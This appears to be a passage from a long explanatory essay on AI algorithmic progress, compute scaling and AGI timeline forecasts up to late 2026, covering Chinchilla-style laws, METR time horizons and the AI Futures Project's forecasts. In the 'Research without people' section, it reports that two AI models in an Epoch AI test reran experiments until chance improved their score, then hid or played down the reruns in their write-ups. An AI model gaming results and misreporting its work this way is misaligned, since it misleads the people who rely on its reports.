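The eight-month figure is an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, and had enough information to use 231 of the models. They then took Chinchilla's equation and let a model's parameters and tokens count for more the later it appeared:

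$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is the reference year, and α′ and β′ are the rates of progress that best fit the data. They compared about 90 versions of this equation by how well each predicted results they had held back. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over two years, that interval corresponds to gains of about 3 to 40 times.

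Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets.

They cautioned that their data did not directly show a 22,000-fold gain, and that the effects of new methods and larger budgets were hard to separate because the two tended to arrive together. They also warned that some methods might help only large models. If so, using the methods of 2023 on a computer from 2014 would not get 22,000 times as much out of it.

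### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed modern components from small transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute training then needed. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the main design before the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (in which each token passes through only part of the model) brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

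Most of the missing gain, they argue, depends on scale. When they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the transformers' loss fell along a steeper line. To see what this does, take two methods whose avoidable loss falls as C to the power −a and −b, where the newer method has the larger exponent b. The compute that the old method needs to match the new one grows as C^(b/a), so the gain in efficiency grows as C^(b/a − 1). With made-up exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute:

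| Compute used with the new method | Efficiency gain over the old method |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 times |
| 10²² | 20 times |
| 10²⁶ | 200 times |

A university group limited to 10¹⁸ operations gets a gain of 2 from the method. Someone who follows the industry from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁶ operations will see the gain rise from 2 to 200, and may call this a hundredfold improvement in algorithms since the method appeared, even though nobody has invented anything new in that time.

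Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured lines to 2023 budgets of about 10²² operations and could account for an efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. This total is the product of a factor of 352 from the move to transformers, a factor of 3.7 from the switch from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's, and the rest from changes that help equally at any scale. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Overall, efficiency grew 2.1 times a year, against 2.83 for Ho and colleagues. A developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ operations may have gained only 20 times over the whole period, less than the roughly 32 times that Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, gives over a decade.

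The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 figure extends the lines by a factor of about 100,000. Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute went wrong over a shorter extrapolation, because of problems with the smallest models. Better-tuned LSTMs could also narrow the gap. The exact figure of 352 is therefore not very reliable. The general finding is more secure, because the gap between LSTMs and transformers widened within the experiments, from 8 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one.

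Scale dependence also makes the annual rate of progress depend on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the annual rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

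More recent figures are hard to compare with these. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, mentions rumours that the leading companies now gain a factor of 10 a year, but nobody has published the measurements behind them. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning and reasoning. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer takes more compute to produce.

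This mostly supports premise 4. If past efficiency gains grew because compute budgets grew, efficiency was never a full substitute for more chips. But a company that stops expanding an already large cluster is better off than the university group, because it gets the full benefit of a new method at its current scale as soon as someone finds it. It misses only the extra benefit that a larger cluster would have brought.

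### DeepSeek and the Jevons argument

In January 2025, investors briefly acted as though premise 4 were false. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released its V3 model in December. On 20 January it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. The V3 technical report gave the training cost as $5.6 million, and many people took this as the cost of catching up with American companies that were spending billions.

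DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million processor-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covered V3's pretraining, its extension to longer documents, and its later training. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and test runs. The figure also excluded salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors, a model Nvidia had made to comply with American export controls. It works out to about $2,700 per processor, a small fraction of the price of one. R1's reinforcement learning cost extra, though DeepSeek later put that at only $294,000.

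So the figure was a fair price for the final run, but it is a poor guide to what it takes to build such a company. The run was efficient because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 22 per parameter in the full model, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An ordinary model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would have needed about 18 times as many.

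Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded that people would use far more AI if it became cheaper. He cited the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

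Whether that raises the demand for chips depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists call elasticity. Suppose that new methods cut the compute per answer to a tenth and the price falls in proportion:

| Elasticity | Growth in use | Total compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times as much |

The Jevons argument is right only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. Showing that would require evidence that paid use grew by a larger factor than the price fell, for models of the same quality. Use that companies subsidise, or that comes from features customers didn't ask for, is weaker evidence. Idle older chips and falling rental prices would be evidence against the argument.

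Spending kept rising. Alphabet's capital spending was $52.5 billion in 2024. A week after the crash, it announced a plan to spend about $75 billion in 2025, and it spent about $91 billion. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025. The prediction that cheap training would soon shrink the market was wrong, but these figures don't establish the Jevons effect, because companies invest based on the sales they expect. Models also became more capable over the same months, which would have raised demand regardless of price.

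If every tenfold increase in effective compute is worth the same amount of money to a developer, better methods do not change its most profitable training budget. If value instead rises in proportion to the fall in avoidable loss, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the best budget by 27%, using the exponent of 0.155. Greater efficiency raises the best budget only when value grows faster than the logarithm of effective compute, for example because the best model takes most of the market.

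### AI that improves its own algorithms

A more radical challenge to premise 4 is that AI systems might do the research themselves and improve fast enough to reach or surpass AGI on existing chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a common way to judge this, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If the result, r, is 1.5, doubling research inputs makes the algorithms 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers and progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, the chips can run only 1.4 times as many, and progress slows down.

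Scale-dependent methods make r look too high, because past gains came while compute was growing. But Davidson expects the error to be small, since companies probably compare each new model with the previous year's methods, not with an LSTM. For example, a hypothetical company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ with last year's methods, a gain of 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should test the new methods at last year's budget of 10²⁵ operations, where the gain might be 2.5 times.

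Even that correction can matter, because on a logarithmic scale going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter, which would take an r of 1.2 below the threshold of 1. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress and asks them to publish the comparison.

### The evidence from Anthropic

AI already does much of the work at the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from the code figures that researchers became more than twice as productive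 if the code is as good as before, but others at METR disagree.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

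The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. Large-scale reinforcement learning could instead explain the start of the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI contributed in late 2025.

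If METR is right, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

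$$\text{pace of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

Under an assumed formula, going two to three times as fast with no extra compute takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which is consistent with Cotra's figure, but that figure is inferred from the formula. A direct measurement exists only for a narrower question. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training script run faster, and those with Claude Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6.

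### Research without people

All of these figures describe people working with AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of models working without people. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

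Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably learned the human method in training still failed to match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the idea. The test covers only one invention, and the companies have stronger models in-house, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI could already run the whole research process. It is reasonably consistent with METR's result if people still choose the directions and catch the mistakes.

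### Whether experiments need more compute

Even if AI becomes able to replace the researchers, it will still have to test its ideas. Under Cotra's formula, a hundred times the labour on a fixed cluster makes algorithmic progress only ten times as fast. The limit may be stricter, because some ideas show their value only in large runs, and a fixed cluster can do only a limited number of those. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might even do worse than its predecessor in a small test but better at full scale. Anthropic also lists the supply of compute and energy among the things that could stall the trend.

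Better researchers can get more from each experiment. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model must speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Gains like that would let the same chips run many more experiments, although a company's production code leaves much less room for improvement.

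Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the acceleration at Anthropic counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It does not count against the more moderate view that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace, because a doubling is compatible with such a cap. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

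Anthropic's compute was also growing, so we can't tell from its record what AI researchers would achieve on a cluster of fixed size. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware has become more likely but "could still go either way". Premise 4 is well supported for companies that want to stay ahead of one another, but it remains unproven for the compute that AGI requires until a developer tries this with fixed hardware or publishes how its new methods perform at old compute budgets.

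## Dating AGI by training compute

To turn a compute trend into a date, a forecaster picks the amount of effective compute that AGI would take, projects how fast the largest training runs will grow, and reads off the year when they reach the threshold. If the largest run today has effective compute F, the threshold is T, and effective compute grows by g factors of ten a year, then

$$\text{years until AGI} = \frac{\log_{10}(T/F)}{g}$$

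When effective compute grows fast, forecasters can get a usable date from a very uncertain threshold. Suppose developers quadruple their physical compute every year while better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months. Effective compute then grows about elevenfold a year, so g is close to 1, and a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by only about a year. If physical compute stayed constant while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, that error would move the date by more than two years.

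### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the threshold. Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, weighs six possible thresholds for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors, about 10⁴¹ operations. The genome anchor bases the number of parameters on the amount of information in human DNA. The remaining three assume a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and they differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance: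 seconds or minutes, hours or days, or months or years. The threshold rises in proportion to this time because each round of feedback takes more computation.

Cotra's median date was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research now seemed sufficient and because training on short tasks looked more promising.

GPT-4 passed the lifetime anchor by 2023 without transforming the economy, so that anchor was too low for the algorithms of the time. The assumed growth was also too slow. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, a gain of about 5 times from 2020 to 2026. With the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues measured, the gain would be about 500 times.

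In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) objected that Cotra's combined range spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. They also thought models like Cotra's were hard to test, because these models forecast human-level AI but no earlier milestones.

### The direct approach

Barnett and Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI, derived their compute threshold from a scaling law. They assumed that a model is at least as competent as a human expert if an expert cannot tell their work apart. The *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example of a code repository that could have come from either an expert programmer or an AI. But a model can be competent without imitating humans, as a Go program is when it plays superbly in a style no one would mistake for human. The compute needed for imitation is therefore an upper limit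 on the compute needed for competence.

The loss above the floor, L − E, determines how quickly a judge can tell the difference. Imagine a perfect judge who reads a text token by token and knows how probable each token would be if a person had written it and if the model had. The judge starts undecided, and each token shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by L − E on average. To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the average shift towards the truth is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76. Human judges miss much of the evidence and need s times as many tokens. The number of tokens k that a human judge needs is therefore

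$$k \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{L - E}$$

With Hoffmann's constants, Chinchilla's loss was about 0.25 above the irreducible loss. A perfect judge would need about 7 tokens to recognise its text as machine-written, and a human judge who needs 50 times as much text would need about 350 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs.

In an interactive version of the forecast, Epoch AI's middle estimate of s was 53. For k it used a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, chosen with the length of a scientific paper in mind. The table uses s = 50 and assumes that developers always split their compute optimally between parameters and tokens. The years are based on an assumed effective compute of 10²⁵ operations at the start of 2023, growing tenfold every year.

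| Tokens the judge needs | Loss above the floor | Compute with the original constants | Compute with the refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.044 | 4 × 10²⁸ (2026) | 7 × 10²⁶ (2024) |
| 20,000 | 0.0044 | 10³⁵ (2033) | 3 × 10³² (2030) |
| 200,000 | 0.00044 | 4 × 10⁴¹ (2039) | 10³⁸ (2036) |

Refitting the constants lowers the requirement by a factor of about 50 in the first row, 400 in the second and 3,400 in the third. The requirement falls because the refitted floor is higher, which puts Chinchilla closer to it, and because the remaining gap closes faster as compute grows. This correction to a curve fitted on models from 2022 moves the date by two or three years.

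The choice of k matters even more. If the language model has to fool the judge for ten times as long, it needs between 400,000 and 3 million times as much compute. Nobody knows the right value of k. Epoch AI called s perhaps the most subjective number in the forecasting model, because it had no reliable data on trained judges' ability to tell the two kinds of text apart. Even with the lower estimate, the middle row also extends the scaling law to more than a hundred million times the compute used for Chinchilla.

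Epoch AI allowed for errors in the constants, but it gave the data term's constant a value of 411 with a standard deviation of 25. The 2024 refit put that constant at 2,085, far outside that range. Epoch AI allowed wider margins for the exponents. Because the method gives an upper limit, it also moved every threshold two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale. That lowers 10³⁵ to about 10³², so this judgment changed the threshold about as much as the refit did.

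With its default settings, the model gave a 57% chance of TAI by 2030 and a median of 2029. Epoch AI warned that these figures were not its authors' overall views. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, another Epoch AI article, argued for a 47% chance of TAI before 2043.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a simpler method in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The essay counts the factors of ten in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and compares the gain in ability to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. More physical compute and better algorithms had each contributed about half a factor of ten a year. If both trends continued, effective compute would grow by roughly another five factors of ten in the four years after GPT-4, and a second jump of similar size would produce a system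 that could do an AI researcher's job. Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

This implies a threshold of about 10³⁰ operations, between the first two rows of the table. The estimate is based on a single comparison with schoolchildren, and a second jump in compute may not bring an equal jump in ability. Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from what the essay calls "unhobbling", which includes letting models reason at length, use tools and work as agents, but the count does not include these gains.

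The gains that Aschenbrenner's forecast did not quantify turned out to matter a great deal. OpenAI's models improved even while their loss stayed nearly constant. By late 2026 models worked as agents and wrote most of Anthropic's code, roughly as he had predicted, but much of the progress came from these unquantified gains. His success in forecasting ability is therefore weak evidence that the compute threshold was right.

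### METR's time horizon

METR avoids the threshold in compute by measuring ability and extrapolating it over time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Software engineers do each task while METR times them, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. METR then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success, p, on a task that takes people t minutes:

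$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

A model's time horizon is the value of t, the time people need to complete a task, at which its probability of success p is one half. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. A model may finish such a task much faster.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November 2026 update that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach tasks that take a person a work month in about seven months. At the old pace, it would take a little over a year.

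Even specialists who use the measure have underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how, by early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and the forecast already looked much too low. The later figure of a work week is near the top of Cotra's range, though the comparison is only rough because METR has since added longer tasks.

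The individual estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model succeeded at most of the tasks and few were long enough to show its limit. The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they are getting harder to measure.

### What the statisticians found

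Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length, measured by how long it takes people, makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data and found it close to METR's assumption at most lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

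Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted held-out results better than METR's. It mostly changed the horizons of models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and they do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' estimated ability instead of their horizons, and rescaled it, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. So the METR chart may be a sound record of software ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. A forecast of month-long tasks assumes that difficulty will keep rising steadily with length for tasks longer than the present ones, and they see no reason in principle why it should.

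The human times are uncertain too. METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

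Much work also needs a success rate well above 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord points out that going from 50% to 80% reliability on the same tasks would take two more doublings of the time horizon, or about 14 months at the rate then. The half-life in the title refers to a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Under that assumption, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

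The strongest challenge to extrapolating from METR's chart comes from data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it would only delay a forecast, by about a year and a half at the present pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be more serious because, as METR noted in its 2025 paper, distant forecasts depend much more on the doubling rate than on constant errors in the horizon. Naam's evidence for a slower rate at OpenAI covers only June to October 2026, so the size of the gap is better established than its growth.

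### If compute grows more slowly

Training compute grew exponentially over the same years as the time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if that growth slowed. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. If both kinds of compute grow together, then in the long run

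$$\text{growth of horizon} = \gamma\,(1 + r) \times \text{growth of compute}$$

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale. γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute with algorithms held fixed, and r is the percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more experiment compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon also halves.

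They checked part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in compute but share training methods. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, one shared slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each group of results, or 95% after correcting for how well each developer split its compute. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the trend levelled off slightly at the high end.

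The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If returns to compute also diminish, as the levelling off might indicate, the delays would be longer.

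The formula fitted the old trend well. With γ ≈ 0.45 and r ≈ 0.95, the values Whitfill and colleagues use in an appendix, it gives a doubling time of just under seven months when compute grows fourfold a year. But compute would have to grow more than thirteenfold a year to produce the 3.6-month doubling time of 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so something the formula leaves out has probably changed.

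Reinforcement learning is one candidate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised estimates at the start of 2026, noted that horizons were already growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The slowdown had not appeared by November. Another candidate is AI's own contribution to research, which Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded. They treat compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress, so their model rules out a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. Their warning about a slowdown applies only while that assumption holds.

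### No law links a loss to an ability

All of these dates depend on a judgment about how much compute or ability AGI requires. Events in late 2026 showed that any single scale is a poor guide to the order in which AI gains abilities.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

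For its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR researchers routinely design usable tests, while mathematicians had failed for decades to prove VP ≠ VNP. A forecaster who ranked tasks by human effort would have put them in the opposite order. Feedback probably explains much of the difference. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts, but nobody can automatically score a research direction or a philosophical judgment. Training compute doesn't measure how easy an answer is to check or how much a developer has trained on that kind of task.

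The proofs also show a weakness in the direct approach. A proof checker accepts a correct proof whether or not it looks like a mathematician's work. Developers gave models this ability by rewarding right answers in training, without first making the models indistinguishable from human experts. The upper limit may still be valid, but it is of little use for predicting when such abilities will arrive.

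Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training alone. If they are right, a forecast that dates AGI by when loss will reach some lower value would give the wrong date.

Dating AGI by time horizon also requires choosing a threshold. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used time horizons to date the "automated coder", AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. One reason was faster measured growth in time horizons. Another was that Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the required 80% horizon from three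 years of human work to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast puts less weight on compute thresholds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, a company with this technology would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which would meet most definitions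 of AGI, will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. From its estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, none of their forecasts had given that more than a 4% chance by November. They then tried several methods:

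| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of improvement in models' research judgment | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

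The methods agree fairly well, but most of them start from the same few months of data from one company, so they are not independent. If the acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the case for moving the date is much weaker. Older evidence also suggests a slower pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, later revised to 75%. But the new estimate of AI's contribution is five months ahead of the same scenario. Expecting 2027 is reasonable if the acceleration is real and continues, but there is little evidence for either so far.

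*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion on 27 November between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who helped refit the Chinchilla equation and now works at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. They disagree mainly about the software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself through many factors of ten on a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this can happen. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects progress to speed up sharply afterwards.

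If Kokotajlo is right, the date depends mostly on how soon AI can do the research, and growth in training compute after that matters much less. Erdil's view implies that developers will still need more chips and data, and that a slowdown of the kind Whitfill and colleagues studied could delay it by years. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI in that year that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, and his median for full automation is 2040.

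## How much compute and memory larger models need

A scaling law gives a number of arithmetic operations. To work out how much hardware to order, a company also has to decide how quickly a training run should finish and estimate how much people will use the model afterwards. The training deadline mostly determines the number of chips needed for training. Later use has more effect on the demand for memory, and scaling laws don't predict how much a model will be used.

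### From operations to chips

Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations by the formula C ≈ 6ND. One Nvidia H100 processor can realistically do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the speed Meta achieved on each of 16,384 H100s while training its largest Llama 3 model, according to *Checkmate* (2025). The H100's theoretical peak is about two and a half times as high. At the lower speed, a thousand H100s do 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would train Chinchilla in about 1.5 million seconds, or 17 days.

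The same division works for larger runs. This table gives the number of such processors that would finish each run in 100 days:

| Training run | Operations | Processors for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 170 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026), estimate | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 270,000 |

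The last two rows need some explanation. GPT-6 Astra has the highest of Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for notable models, according to Our World in Data. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so another model may have used more. The estimates should cover both pretraining and later training, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

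Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

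A current frontier training run could take anywhere from under 30,000 to nearly 300,000 H100s. Newer chips reduce the number. Google's TPU v7 has 2.3 times the peak speed of the H100, so about 120,000 of them could train GPT-6 Astra in 100 days if they ran at the same fraction of their peak.

According to Our World in Data, compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The periods differ, but if both rates continued, the largest runs would have to use a growing share of the world's new chips or last longer.

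### Memory for training

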